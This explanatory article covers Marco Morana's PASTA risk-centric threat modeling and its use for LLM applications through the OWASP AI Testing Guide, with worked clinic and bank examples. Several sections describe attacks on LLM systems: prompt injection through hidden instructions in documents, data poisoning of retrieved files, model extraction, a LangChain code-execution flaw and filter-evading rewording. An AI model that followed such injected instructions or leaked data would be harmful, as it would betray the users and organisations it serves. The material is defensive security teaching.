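# Marco Morana on risk-centric threat modeling for LLM and generative AI applications

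## Who is Marco Morana, and what is risk-centric threat modeling?

Marco Morana is an application-security architect who spent much of his career in banking and now teaches and advises on threat modeling. A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it and how, and what to do about it. Morana is best known for PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, a seven-stage method he created with the security consultant Tony UcedaVelez. They call it risk-centric because teams using it rank threats by the harm they would probably do to the organisation's objectives, not just by technical severity. More recently, Morana has turned to applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

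Marco Morana started out as an aerospace engineer. In *Building Secure Foundations*, he recalls working on a satellite that flew from the Space Shuttle, and then on a secure email system for NASA's mission communications, which drew him towards computer security. He later held senior security posts at Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase. At Citi he assessed the architecture of blockchain pilots and wrote the bank's first security standards for blockchain, according to his biography on The Portobello Bookshop's page for *Blockchain Application Security*. Fraud was a steady theme in his talks, which included ones on banking malware (London, 2012), online payments (Venice, 2013), and account takeovers and wire fraud (London, 2015), according to his *Talks and presentations*. In the last two, he proposed risk-based threat modeling as the remedy.

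Morana has done much of his public work through OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes open guidance on software security. According to his OWASP conference biography, he led the foundation's 2013 guide for chief information security officers, which includes ways to estimate what a breach would cost. The biography also lists him and Matteo Meucci of Synapsed.ai as co-leaders of OWASP's AI Testing Guide, which was released in November 2025. UcedaVelez was already presenting all seven stages of PASTA at an OWASP conference in 2012, though the biography dates PASTA to 2015, the year of the book.

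Morana now runs Threat Modeling Academy, a training company he founded, and consults as a "field CISO" (a security chief who advises customers) for Avocado Systems, which makes threat-modeling and security-automation tools. He therefore has a commercial interest in the practice he recommends.

### Threat, vulnerability and risk

A programmer might build a clinic's website so that whatever a visitor types into the appointment search box goes straight into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of database code can then make the database run it. That error is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attack can use. The threat is that a thief could use the search box to copy the patient records. Risk combines the likelihood of that theft with the resulting loss from fines, lawsuits and departing patients. The same vulnerability would carry far less risk on a site that holds only opening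 hours.

UcedaVelez's slides *Real World Threat Modeling Using the PASTA Methodology* (2012) define these terms slightly differently. In them, a threat is an undesired event, and an attack is the action that exploits a vulnerability to cause it. UcedaVelez adds that countermeasures do not act on threats directly. For example, rewriting the search box removes the weakness, but the thief remains. He also counts intangible things, such as a company's reputation, as assets, and notes that what counts as an asset depends on one's perspective. A security team therefore has to consult the business when it lists the assets.

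### The seven stages of PASTA

UcedaVelez and Morana (2015) set out the method in *Risk Centric Threat Modeling*, a book of nearly 700 pages. They complain in the *Preface* that weak risk management and "predictable security testing" had produced bloated and ineffective responses. In the chapter *Intro to PASTA*, they propose developing countermeasures "commensurate to the value of the assets being protected" instead. The 2012 slides illustrate the method's stages with an online bank that has three million registered customers.

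In the first stage, the team defines objectives. It collects business requirements, applicable regulations and earlier risk assessments, and produces an application profile and a list of security requirements. For the bank, the profile records that the site faces the internet, holds confidential personal data and moves money, so its inherent risk is high. The team then matches each business objective with a security requirement. For the objective of complying with US identity-theft law, for instance, the requirement is a written program for detecting the warning signs of identity theft. UcedaVelez wants the team to consider regulation at this stage but not to let it drive the analysis.

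The team next defines the technical scope. It reviews design documents, including network layouts, lists of protocols, and diagrams of how a login or payment proceeds. From these documents, it lists the components and data at each level of the system, along with the controls that already protect them, such as encryption and input checks.

In stage three, the team decomposes the application. Starting from the inventory, it lists every kind of user, every action each can take, and every path that data follows. The main output is a data flow diagram. The bank's diagram traces a request from the customer's browser to a web server, then to an application server, and through a messaging system to the mainframe that executes transfers. It also marks the trust boundaries, where data crosses from a less trusted zone into a more trusted one. The team also produces an analysis of which controls protect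 which transactions.

The fourth stage, threat analysis, is the first to consider attackers. The team combines what it knows about the application with evidence of real attacks from its own logs and incident reports, outside intelligence feeds, and past assessments. It then lists the probable threats and the kinds of attack that would carry them out. For example, an attacker could steal personal data through database injection, the kind of attack that endangered the clinic, or by intercepting traffic between customer and bank.

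This reliance on evidence has a drawback. *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a teaching chapter from the University of Wisconsin, explains that working from known threats directs effort at attacks that have succeeded somewhere, but will miss threats that arise from the unique design of the system at hand. It also notes that a team can look for those threats as well. The method gives less help with finding them, which is a real limitation for a young technology with a short record of incidents.

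In stage five, the team looks for vulnerabilities. It starts with the threat list and the results of code reviews, scans and penetration tests (attempts by hired testers to break in), and matches the weaknesses it finds to the threats that could exploit them. Having the threat list first helps the team choose which weaknesses to start with and which to leave, since it can't pursue them all equally. UcedaVelez shows 42 entries from a public catalogue of software weaknesses and mentions about 550 more.

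In attack modeling, the sixth stage, the team links threats to vulnerabilities and works out whether an attack would succeed from start to finish. The output is usually an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root and the steps that lead to it on the branches. In the bank's tree, a fraudster infects a customer's computer through a phishing email or a malicious advertisement, records the customer's keystrokes, logs in through that computer and sends money to an accomplice's account. The team also compares each normal use of the site with how it could be abused. The bank recognises customers partly by their computer and location. A fraudster can defeat this check by connecting through the victim's computer, which a list of the bank's controls would not reveal.

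The seventh stage, risk and impact analysis, takes in everything gathered so far and produces a ranking of the risks that remain and a plan of countermeasures for those the business will not accept. UcedaVelez condenses the calculation into one line:

Risk = [(tp × vp) / c] × i

According to the notes on his slide, tp and vp are the probabilities of the threat and the vulnerability, c stands for countermeasures, and i is the impact, meaning the financial damage an attack could do. The attack simulation in PASTA's name is meant to improve the probability estimates. In an invented example, a flaw in the bank's transfer page has a threat probability of 0.5, a vulnerability probability of 0.4, countermeasures rated 2 and a possible loss of $2 million, which gives a risk of $200,000. A flaw in the staff canteen's menu page is much easier to exploit, with both probabilities at 0.9 and countermeasures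 rated 1, but the possible loss is only $10,000, so the risk is $8,100. The transfer page therefore ranks first by risk, although the canteen page would rank first by ease of attack.

The formula is more useful for ranking findings than for measuring risk, because its dollar result is no more accurate than the guesses used to calculate it. The slide gives no scale for c, and a team cannot rate an unprotected system at zero because the formula divides by c.

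Each stage feeds the next, so a gap early on affects later stages. VerSprite's *The Threat Modeling Process*, a guide from UcedaVelez's consultancy, warns against skipping stages for this reason. It also advises teams to start with whatever diagrams and test reports they have, however outdated, because the work will expose what is missing. Some other firms have adopted the method. GitLab's *Threat Modeling* handbook page says the software company evaluated several popular frameworks and chose PASTA as its base, with a few changes. This is evidence that a working engineering organisation found PASTA usable, but not that it produces safer software.

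### How STRIDE differs

Risk-centric threat modeling is usually compared with STRIDE, which was developed at Microsoft and is one of the oldest and most widely used aids to threat modeling. The name stands for six categories of threat, which Cisco's *What Is Threat Modeling* lists as spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (altering data), repudiation (denying one's actions), information disclosure (leaking information), denial of service (knocking a service offline) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). An engineer goes through a diagram of the system and checks each part for all six.

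STRIDE is quick to learn and needs no input from the finance department. But its six categories are the same for the bank's transfer page and the canteen menu, so an engineer can't use them to decide which one to spend money protecting. PASTA provides a way to decide, but it takes much more work. A team could also use both. The Wisconsin chapter matches PASTA's fourth stage to the step in Microsoft's method where engineers identify threats, so the team could go through STRIDE's categories there and then continue with PASTA's remaining stages. This would also help with threats that have no history yet, since STRIDE does not depend on incident reports.

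The consultancy Shostack + Associates, which says STRIDE has been useful for more than 25 years, argues in its *PHANTOM B Whitepaper* that STRIDE may not always cover the threats specific to generative AI. It offers a separate mnemonic for the LLM parts of a system.

### LLM applications and Morana's work on them

An LLM application consists of a model and the software around it. The model produces text in response to a prompt, which normally combines the user's question with standing instructions from the developer. Many applications also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and adds them to the prompt so that the model can answer from a company's own files. Some applications connect the model to tools that let it send an email, query a database or run code. Like other software, these applications also have logins, servers and stored data. Amazon's cloud division,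 AWS, reminds its customers that the LLM is only one part of a larger workload, and that familiar dangers such as stolen credentials still apply to the rest.

Morana's public record on such systems is recent and consists largely of course descriptions, talk abstracts and work with co-authors. One early item is "Threat Modeling AI and Blockchain Applications", a 25-minute talk for OWASP's Italian chapter in Cagliari. The talk dates from 2025, although his website gives 2024. OWASP's agenda for 19 June 2025 lists him at 17:00 (OWASP, 2025), and the programme for the previous year's Cagliari event does not include him (OWASP, 2024). The similar venue and date probably explain the error.

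In June 2026 he was on the programme of OWASP's European conference in Vienna twice. On the 24th, Morana (2026) offered a one-day course on threat modeling AI applications. It covered attacks such as prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions), data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from or retrieves) and model theft. The next day, Meucci and Morana (2026) were scheduled to give a half-hour talk on the AI Testing Guide, about turning the threats in a threat model into tests that engineers can run. They also offered a one-day course on the guide at OWASP's US conference that November.

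Some of Morana's other courses teach people to use LLMs to help build threat models of any kind of system, rather than to model threats to LLM applications. One is "AI-Powered Threat Modeling", scheduled for Cagliari in June 2026. In *Course Material*, Morana also reports writing a four-hour web course on this subject for EC-Council, a body that certifies security professionals.

Morana's description of the Vienna course doesn't mention PASTA, the method he helped to create. It lists the AI Testing Guide, two other AI security frameworks, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST and a public catalogue of attacks on AI. The books, guides and courses on his teaching page don't include a full seven-stage PASTA model of an LLM application, though a blog post or recording may contain one. An unsigned walkthrough called *LLM Infrastructure* applies PASTA to a company's LLM platform, but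 it doesn't credit Morana. Until a model of his own is found, any account of how he would apply all seven stages to a chatbot has to be reconstructed from the 2015 method. The closest published work with his name on it is the threat model in the AI Testing Guide, which he wrote with others and which divides an LLM application into four layers: application, model, data and infrastructure.

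## How is an LLM application modeled and tested?

In the abstract of their Vienna talk, Meucci and Morana outline how to find and test the weaknesses of an LLM application. They divide the application into its four layers and look for threats in each, using the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of ten leading risk categories. They then turn each threat into a testable hypothesis and check it with test cases from the AI Testing Guide and ordinary security tools.

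Meucci and Morana argue that trustworthy AI comes from "systematic, repeatable testing" rather than from design assumptions or policy statements. Suppose the clinic from the earlier example adds a chatbot to its website. The chatbot uses retrieval to answer questions from the clinic's leaflets and, once a patient logs in, from that patient's records. The clinic promises in its privacy policy that no patient will see another's records. In their view, nobody should rely on that promise until a tester has logged in as one patient and tried to access another's records.

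According to OWASP (2025), Morana and Meucci also wrote the first draft of the guide, between April and June 2025. The foundation then invited contributions from its community before publishing version 1. *The OWASP AI Testing Guide*, a short description on Morana's website, presents the guide as a way to understand and manage security risks. OWASP describes it with a slightly different emphasis, saying that "security is not sufficient" and that testers should examine trustworthiness as a whole, which includes bias, false statements and models that get worse over time.

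### Placing threats on a map

In the clinic's chatbot, the application layer would include the chat window and the code that combines a patient's question with retrieved documents. The model layer is the LLM. The data layer would include the examples the model learned from and the clinic's leaflets and records. The infrastructure layer would include the servers, storage and software libraries that everything runs on.

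The division is useful because the same threat can have different causes and remedies in different layers. For instance, the guide has two tests for model theft. The application-layer test covers outsiders who reconstruct a model's behaviour from many queries, and the infrastructure-layer test covers theft during the model's development. Limiting the number of queries would hinder the outsiders, but not a thief who copies the model's files from a developer's server.

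The same four divisions appear in Google's *SAIF Map*, a diagram from the company's Secure AI Framework that shows how organisations build and run AI systems. Kumar's *OWASP AI Testing Guide 2025*, a summary of the guide for a company that sells AI-security training, reports that the guide breaks down a system in a way that closely aligns with SAIF. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* traces 15 risks through the development process and marks where each one enters and where people can notice it, which are often different places. If someone slips a false dosage into one of the clinic's leaflets, the error enters through the data layer, but patients see it in the chatbot's answers. A tester who looked only at the chat window might blame the model, and the clinic could pay for a new one without correcting the leaflet.

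This is probably why the guide uses a component diagram. The OWASP Top 10 lists risks, but a tester also needs to know which part of the system to attack. The SAIF diagram also helps because it covers ordinary software as well as the model. Google warns that attackers who tamper with a model's source code, or with the tools used to build it, could drastically change how the model behaves. Its first recommendation for this layer is conventional security, such as protecting the network and controlling who can log in to the machines.

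### How the guide relates to PASTA

Kumar says a team can use the guide with PASTA, STRIDE or MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so PASTA is one option among several even though one of its creators helped to write the guide. He adds that the guide refers to MAESTRO, a method for modeling threats to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* presents MAESTRO as a layer-by-layer approach for systems that older methods do not fully capture.

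The guide's chapter titles support this. In OWASP's repository, the part on threat modeling has chapters on identifying AI threats, mapping OWASP's threats to the architecture, and identifying threats to responsible AI ("RAI"). These subjects overlap with PASTA's middle stages. None of the titles corresponds to PASTA's first stage, on business objectives, or its last, on the losses an attack could cause. Titles are weak evidence, but the abstract of the Vienna talk doesn't mention business objectives or losses either.

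A team that wants a risk-centric result would probably have to add the steps before and after testing itself, but it could borrow them from a sister project, the OWASP AI Exchange. The approach in the Exchange's *AI security testing* starts with objectives that fit the organisation's legal and risk-management requirements. After the tests, the team assesses the risks, decides which to fix first and calculates what risk remains.

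### From a component to a known flaw

Mapping threats to components also lets a team link a general worry about AI to specific software. The clinic could start with user input, where a patient's question enters the chatbot. It would list the software that handles the question, which might include LangChain, an open-source library for connecting language models to other programs. It would then list the threats there. A patient, or someone posing as one, could use prompt injection to make the model ignore the clinic's instructions, try to extract another patient's data, or send so many long questions that the service slows down.

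The next step is to check whether the software has known flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue lists publicly reported flaws in particular products, each with its own number. CVE-2023-29374 concerns a feature for solving maths problems in LangChain versions up to 0.0.131. The model wrote a short program and LangChain ran it, so a user could type text that made the model write a malicious program, and LangChain would run that too. If the clinic had used this feature to add up patients' bills, a stranger could have run code on its server through the chat window.

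A second catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists the kinds of mistake that produce such flaws. The LangChain flaw belongs under CWE-74, which covers injection, where a program passes outside text to another component without removing the parts that the component will treat as commands. The clinic's old search box had the same broad kind of weakness, although there was no model between the visitor and the command.

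The clinic can use the CVE number to check whether it runs an affected version and, if so, update it. Its developers can use the CWE entry to look for the same mistake in their own code, which won't have a CVE number if only the clinic uses it. The clinic has to test whether its chatbot resists prompt injection, because it can't learn this from either catalogue. Models tend to follow instructions wherever they appear, and this tendency isn't confined to one version, so an update won't remove it.

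### The test catalogue

In December 2025, OWASP's repository held 32 tests, divided among the four layers. Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*, a summary of the published guide, lists the same 32. Version 1 was still the latest on OWASP's project page in March 2026.

| Layer | Tests | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Prompt injection, sensitive data leakage, false statements, users' over-reliance on AI |
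| Model | 7 | Poisoned training data, working out whether a given record was in the training data, goal alignment |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Tampering with outside software, exhaustion of computing resources, model theft during development |
| Data | 5 | Exposure of training data, dataset diversity, consent |

For each test, according to Hacker Noob Tips, the tester defines an objective, runs the test, interprets the response and recommends a remedy. The objective is what the test should find out, such as whether the chatbot leaks records, and not a business objective like those PASTA begins with.

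Judging by their titles, about ten of the 32 tests concern harms that need no attacker, such as biased content, toxic output and false statements. The clinic's chatbot, for example, could invent a dosage without anyone attacking it. Testing for such harms departs from threat modeling as Morana and UcedaVelez set it out in 2015, which depends on asking who would attack and why. This is probably why responsible AI threats have a separate chapter.

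Several tests cover sensitive data leakage. One checks for leaks through the application, one for exposure of training data, and one for data that escapes while the system is running. Two more, in the model layer, cover attackers who study a model's answers to learn about its training data. A team that ran only the test with "sensitive data leak" in its title would miss much of the problem.

### Testing for leaked data

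The AI Exchange describes in some detail how to test for this threat. The tester tries to find out whether an attacker can get the system to disclose data that the organisation has identified as sensitive, such as phone numbers or the secret keys that programs use to log in to each other. To do this, the tester collects known attacks from public sources and adapts them to the system. The clinic's tester might create an imaginary patient with a distinctive phone number, log in as somebody else and try to extract the number.

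OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to pair each attack with an automatic check, such as a search for that phone number in the answers. The attacks should also pass through the same filters as real users' questions, since testing the model alone would not show how the product behaves. If outsiders can alter the documents that the chatbot retrieves, the tester should plant attacks there too, so that the test isn't limited to attackers who type into the chat window.

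A similar method can test whether a model leaks its training data. Kumar highlights the guide's advice on "canary insertion", in which developers put unique secret tokens into the training data and watch for them in the model's output. A token in the output proves that the model can leak training data. The model may still leak other data even if no token appears, particularly text that occurred more often in the training data than the token did.

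Under one of the AI Exchange's two standards of failure, which applies to the chatbot as a whole, a test fails if the organisation cannot accept the severity of the harm, given how likely the attack is. The tester can also consider whether the attack would set off an alarm and how quickly staff would respond. Two organisations could therefore run the same test, get the same answers and record different results. That makes it hard to compare products, but it suits a risk-centric approach, because a leaked phone number matters more at a clinic than at a pizzeria that advertises its number.

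The standard for the retrieval system is stricter. The tester bypasses the model, searches the document index with different users' logins, and checks that each user gets only what they are allowed to see. If the index returns a forbidden passage, the system fails, even if the model then refuses to repeat it. The data has already gone where it should not, and only that refusal keeps it from the user.

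The fix depends on the cause of the leak. If the index lacks the permissions on the original records, developers have to copy them over and enforce them at every search. If the index still holds a record that the clinic has deleted or restricted, they have to remove the old copy. Telling the model to keep secrets is not enough. OWASP AI Exchange warns that a control found only in the developer's standing instructions will not withstand prompt injection. After the fix, the tester runs the test again.

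### Why one pass proves little

In conventional software, a tester who repeats the same steps usually gets the same result. An LLM normally picks each word partly at random, so the same attack can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. The AI Exchange therefore tells testers to run each test several times and report how often the attack worked, instead of a single pass or fail.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that an attack on the clinic's chatbot works once in every 20 attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. A tester who tries it once will see the chatbot pass 95% of the time. If the attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is

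(1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works 5% of the time (p = 0.05), twenty attempts would miss the problem 36% of the time, and the tester would need 59 attempts to bring that figure below 5%. If the attack failed 100 times in a row, the tester could conclude only that it probably works less than about 3% of the time. The clinic could still be at risk, because attackers can also try repeatedly. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts.

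A failed test is much more informative than a passed one, because a single leaked record proves that the attack can work. Testers can then repeat the attack to measure how often it works, and use that rate to replace one of the guesses in PASTA's risk formula, the probability of the vulnerability. The rate doesn't measure how likely anyone is to try the attack or how much harm a successful one would do. OWASP AI Exchange adds that testers shouldn't dismiss a rare result if its consequences would be severe.

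Even if a developer turns off most of a model's randomness, an attacker can still replace words with synonyms, change the formatting or encode the text so that a filter doesn't recognise it, or spread the attack over a long conversation. The AI Exchange recommends separate tests for single questions and longer exchanges, because a model that resists an attack on the first turn may fail by the tenth. A success rate therefore applies only to the attacks that the tester tried. It can also go out of date when the developer changes the model, the instructions or the connected tools, so testers should use the same versions as the live product and repeat the tests regularly.

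Teams can reduce the problem by moving safeguards out of the model and into ordinary software. When a chatbot can use tools, for example, the AI Exchange recommends testing the software that controls those tools by sending it forbidden requests directly, bypassing the model. The software should refuse every time, and a tester can check this in the conventional way. In the clinic's case, the records system could check the patient's login before releasing anything to the chatbot. The model's answers would still vary, but it would not have another patient's records to draw on.

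## How does an attack on an AI system become a business risk?

A test can show that an attack on a chatbot works, but a manager who has to pay for the fix also needs to know what a successful attack would cost. OWASP's 2013 *CISO AppSec Guide*, which Morana led, separates technical risk from business risk. Technical risk concerns damage to a system or its data. It becomes business risk when the value of the damaged asset is included. In one of the guide's examples, a database of 100,000 records worth $250 each is open to injection. With a 10% chance of a successful attack each year, the expected annual loss is $2.5 million.

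*Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute by Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, links 11 kinds of attack to technical effects such as leaked information and wasted computing power. A business still has to work out what those effects would cost it.

Morana connects attacks to business risk in general terms. According to his OWASP biography, PASTA links business objectives with threat intelligence and technical controls. But he doesn't trace specific attacks to specific losses in his descriptions of his AI course and the AI Testing Guide. The account below therefore applies PASTA's first and last stages to show what four attacks could cost a bank, and the analysis is not Morana's own. The bank's LLM assistant answers customers' questions, looks up their accounts and retrieves the bank's policies.

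### What four attacks could cost a bank

Prompt injection works because a model can treat an attacker's text as a command. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026) explains that conventional software treats untrusted input as data, while an AI system takes in instructions and conversation as a single stream. The attacker doesn't have to be the person typing. A fraudster could send the bank a complaint letter with hidden instructions, and the model might follow them when an employee asks for a summary. Researchers found a flaw of this general kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025.

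The bank's loss depends on what the assistant can reach. If it can only quote leaflets, the attacker may get only an embarrassing screenshot. If it can read accounts, the attacker may get customers' data, and if it can make payments, the attacker may get their money, which the bank would probably have to repay. The bank could therefore reduce its possible loss by removing the payment tool, even if prompt injection succeeded just as often.

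Data poisoning can happen at the data's source or in storage. Suppose a fraudster changes the telephone number in one of the bank's help documents. The assistant then sends worried customers to the fraudster, who asks for their passwords. The attack first corrupts the bank's information and then compromises customers' accounts. The bank may have to repay the customers, find every altered document and retrain any model trained on them. It may also lose customers who no longer trust the assistant. Poisoning can go unnoticed for months, so the losses can keep growing.

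A thief can steal a model by copying its files, or by sending it many queries and training a second model to imitate the answers. The reference page *model extraction and theft*, which draws on MITRE's catalogue of AI attacks, lists the consequences as stolen intellectual property and economic harm to the victim. The bank would lose a competitive advantage if it had spent heavily on a model that rivals could not easily match. If the bank rents a general-purpose model, the supplier would bear most of that loss. But the thief could use the copy to practise other attacks without the bank detecting them, and a model trained on customers' records might reveal some of those records.

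Sensitive data leakage can result from several attacks or from an accident, such as the assistant retrieving the wrong customer's file. The asset is the customers' data. The bank could face fines and lawsuits, and it could lose customers. For financial companies, the 2013 guide adds the costs of changing account numbers, issuing new cards and covering fraud committed with the stolen data.

Because prompt injection can cause a leak, a team that estimates the losses from each separately may count the same loss twice. PASTA's attack trees show which attacks lead to the same result, so the team can estimate the loss from that result once.

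### How the 2013 guide estimates losses

The guide uses a standard formula:

Expected annual loss = loss per incident × incidents per year

OWASP calculates the loss per incident by multiplying the asset's value by the share that an incident would destroy. In its main example, a company holds a million accounts worth $655 each. An incident costs 4.6% of their total value, about $30.1 million, and happens once every five years, so the expected loss is about $6 million a year. OWASP cites research suggesting that a company should spend about 37% of its expected losses on security, or $2.2 million in this example. If that spending prevented 75% of the losses, it would save about $4.5 million a year, roughly twice its cost.

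The arithmetic is sound, but the two inputs are odd. Both come from US government figures on identity fraud in 2003. The $655 is the average victim's loss, including time spent sorting out the problem at $5.25 an hour, so it isn't necessarily a cost to the company. The 4.6% is the share of the population that suffered identity fraud, which has no obvious connection with how much of a company's data a breach would expose. In an appendix, OWASP uses the same 4.6% as the probability of a loss.

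The appendix also gives a popular shortcut, an average cost per stolen record, which one survey put at $214 for US companies in 2010. But *The True Cost of a Data Breach*, published by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, reports that cost per record explained only about 13% of the variation in losses in the survey's 2013 data. A model that used companies' annual revenue predicted direct costs better, but not indirect costs.

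According to the guide, its estimates are only as good as the data behind them. This limitation is serious even for ordinary breaches, which researchers have studied for years, and attacks on LLM applications have a much shorter history.

### When does a safeguard pay for itself?

An example with invented figures shows how this affects a decision. Suppose the bank's assistant leaks customer data once every two years on average, and each leak costs the bank $400,000. The expected loss is $400,000 × 0.5, or $200,000 a year. If a control costing $60,000 a year prevented 80% of the leaks, it would save $160,000 a year, leaving the bank $100,000 a year better off.

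Now suppose that leaks happen only once every ten years. The expected loss falls to $40,000 a year and the control saves only $32,000, so the bank would lose $28,000 a year by buying it. The control breaks even at this rate:

$60,000 / (0.8 × $400,000) = 0.1875 incidents per year

That is a little more than one leak every five and a half years.

The bank will struggle to find out which side of that line it is on. If leaks occur independently and at a steady rate, the assistant has a 37% chance of running for two years without one at 0.5 incidents a year, and an 82% chance at 0.1. Two clean years would therefore favour the lower rate, but they would be much too weak as evidence to settle the matter. The rate could also jump if someone published a new attack or the bank connected the assistant to another database. Other banks' experience would help only if their assistants had similar access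 and safeguards.

The formula is still useful because it narrows the vague question of whether leaks are "likely" to whether the bank expects them more often than about once every five years. The bank may be able to judge that without settling on an exact rate.

The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. If a theft of the bank's model would cost $2 million, five times as much as a leak, and happen once in a hundred years, its expected loss would be $20,000 a year, a tenth of the original figure for leaks. But nobody has a hundred years of records on model theft. If the true rate were once every ten years, the expected loss would be $200,000 a year, equal to the original figure for leaks.

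An average also doesn't show how much one incident could harm a business. A large bank could absorb a $2 million loss that might bankrupt a start-up. The start-up could reasonably pay more than $20,000 a year to prevent the theft, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

### Estimating with ranges

A team can show its uncertainty by entering ranges into the calculation. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to do this for AI systems in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*. They built a tool, ThreatFinderAI, and tried it with a legal advisory company that was considering using an LLM to draft objection letters.

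The company first made the confidentiality of customer data its main goal. Accuracy and availability mattered less, because an adviser would check every letter and staff could still write letters by hand. An architect then drew a diagram of the planned system, and the tool suggested threats to the data and safeguards against them. Since not every safeguard would work perfectly, the next step was a business-impact analysis, which works out how a security failure would hurt the organisation. If the software that removed customers' names from prompts failed, the company could face fines and lose customers. It could also face a legal dispute if the model copied protected text from a commercial supplier's case files.

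For each consequence, the participants estimated a range for the number of incidents over ten years and a range for the cost per incident, and said how confident they were in both. For lost customers, they estimated zero to five incidents, costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each, with 90% confidence. The tool then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 trials. In each trial, it drew the number of incidents and their costs at random from distributions fitted to the estimates, then added up the losses.

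This produces a spread of possible losses instead of one average. If the invented bank simulated its leaks at 0.5 incidents a year, it would see no leak in about 61% of years, one in 30%, and two or more in 9%. If every leak cost $400,000, the expected loss would be $200,000 a year, but that is less informative than the spread because the bank would never lose that amount in any single year.

The company's results for lost customers ranged from an optimistic 1.18 million francs to a pessimistic 2.67 million, with a middle result of 1.82 million. These figures look too high for the estimates behind them. At 300,000 francs per incident, the midpoint of the cost range, the middle result would require about six incidents, but the highest estimate was five. Von der Assen and colleagues also describe the results as annualised, although the incident estimates cover ten years. Multiplying the midpoints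 of the two ranges gives 750,000 francs over the decade. The ranking is more robust than the amounts, because both calculations put lost customers first, the legal dispute second and fines third.

The paper acknowledges that, with so little data on AI risks, nobody can prove the estimates correct. Running the simulation 100,000 times doesn't help, because every run uses the same guesses. The researchers also ran a separate experiment in which seven people used the tool to model threats to a healthcare platform, and four found all the threats experts considered relevant. But this tested how well people could find threats, not how well they could predict losses. To test the predictions, researchers would have to compare them with companies' actual losses.

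### Losses that fall on other people

Even a perfect estimate of the bank's losses could leave out most of the harm. If the assistant reveals a customer's new address to a violent former partner, the danger to the customer could far outweigh the bank's losses. Counting harm to customers can also change whether a control is worth buying. Suppose each leak costs the bank $400,000 and its customers another $600,000. At 0.1 leaks a year, the $60,000 control would save the bank and its customers a combined $80,000 a year, which is more than it costs. But the bank might turn it down because its own share of the savings would be only $32,000.

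The 2013 guide deals with part of this objection. It lists harm to the people whose data has been exposed among the effects of an incident, and its appendix notes that personal data has a value to the individual and to society. The appendix also gives a test from US case law, under which a company is liable if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of adequate precautions, P is the probability of the loss and L is its size. OWASP uses the victims' losses for L, which is where the $655 comes from. With a probability of 4.6%, a company that could protect a customer for less than about $30 a year would be liable if it didn't. The law can therefore turn harm to customers into a cost for the company, but usually only if the victims discover what happened, prove who caused it and sue. A customer who gets worse advice because the model is biased may never find out.

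Microsoft advises teams to list users' safety and trust as assets, alongside sensitive data. A team could do this in PASTA's first stage without changing the rest of the method, since UcedaVelez already counts intangibles such as reputation as assets.

Microsoft also rejects multiplying impact by likelihood for systems used on a massive scale, since something that happens once in a million interactions could happen thousands of times a day. It recommends ranking risks by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. For example, rare but severe failures might go to a human reviewer, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

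The point about scale is a good reason not to use the probability per conversation, but the annual formula already accounts for scale. If the bank's assistant has 20,000 conversations a day, a one-in-a-million failure will happen about seven times a year, and the formula includes all seven. Microsoft is more persuasive when it argues that some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit, because a team that only compares expected losses has no way to rule those risks out. However, the bank can't decide how much to spend by ranking risks by impact alone. It could rule out the unacceptable harms first, then use expected losses to divide its budget among the remaining risks.

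In the AI Testing Guide, Morana and his co-authors also include harm to users, not only losses to the organisation, in what a team should test for. The guide has a chapter on responsible AI threats, and OWASP counts bias, false statements and unsafe agency (a system taking harmful actions on its own) among the ways AI systems fail. *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained*, a summary by the training company Practical DevSecOps, describes responsible AI as one of the guide's three domains, along with security and privacy.

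Finding such harm is easier than deciding how much it matters compared with a stolen model. In PASTA, that decision starts with the objectives set in the first stage. The security team gets these from the business, so they reflect the interests of customers and outsiders only if someone there raises them. If the bank makes it an objective that its assistant must not endanger customers, the team can rank risks against that objective in the last stage. Without it, the team may count a leaked address only as one more record at $214.

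## Why start from threats and not from a checklist?

Morana thinks it is wrong to begin with a security checklist, where a team checks whether its system has each control on a fixed list, such as encryption and limits on failed logins. In the essay about his career, he writes that he approaches security "not as a checklist, but as an architectural discipline". Before anyone builds a system, he wants the team to trace how information will move through it, who will have access, and which paths an attacker could take.

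In the essay, Morana states his conviction more than he argues for it. He also gave a two-part interview on risk-centric threat modeling in August 2022 to *Threat Modeling Insider*, a newsletter from the consultancy Toreon. On his website, he describes the interview mainly through a pun, that threat modeling can be as much fun as cooking pasta. His reasons, which are claims about systems, attackers and costs, are clearer in the essay and the 2015 book.

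UcedaVelez and Morana want security measures to match the harm a threat could do, because systems differ in what they protect. If a clinic and a pizzeria installed the same chatbot, a reviewer using a checklist of controls would give both the same score, even though only the clinic holds medical records.

Attackers also combine weaknesses. Suppose a company publishes its staff directory, and its password-reset page asks employees to name their manager. A reviewer might reasonably rate each as minor, but together they could let a stranger take over an account.

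Changing a design also costs less before anyone has built it. Morana gives no figure for this, but Microsoft's *Threat modeling with dev ops* cites an old NIST estimate that a design flaw costs about 40 times more to fix in finished software. No single multiplier will fit every LLM application, because some changes stay easy and others don't. Developers can reword a chatbot's standing instructions in minutes at any stage, but cutting off its access to email is much harder once customers rely on it.

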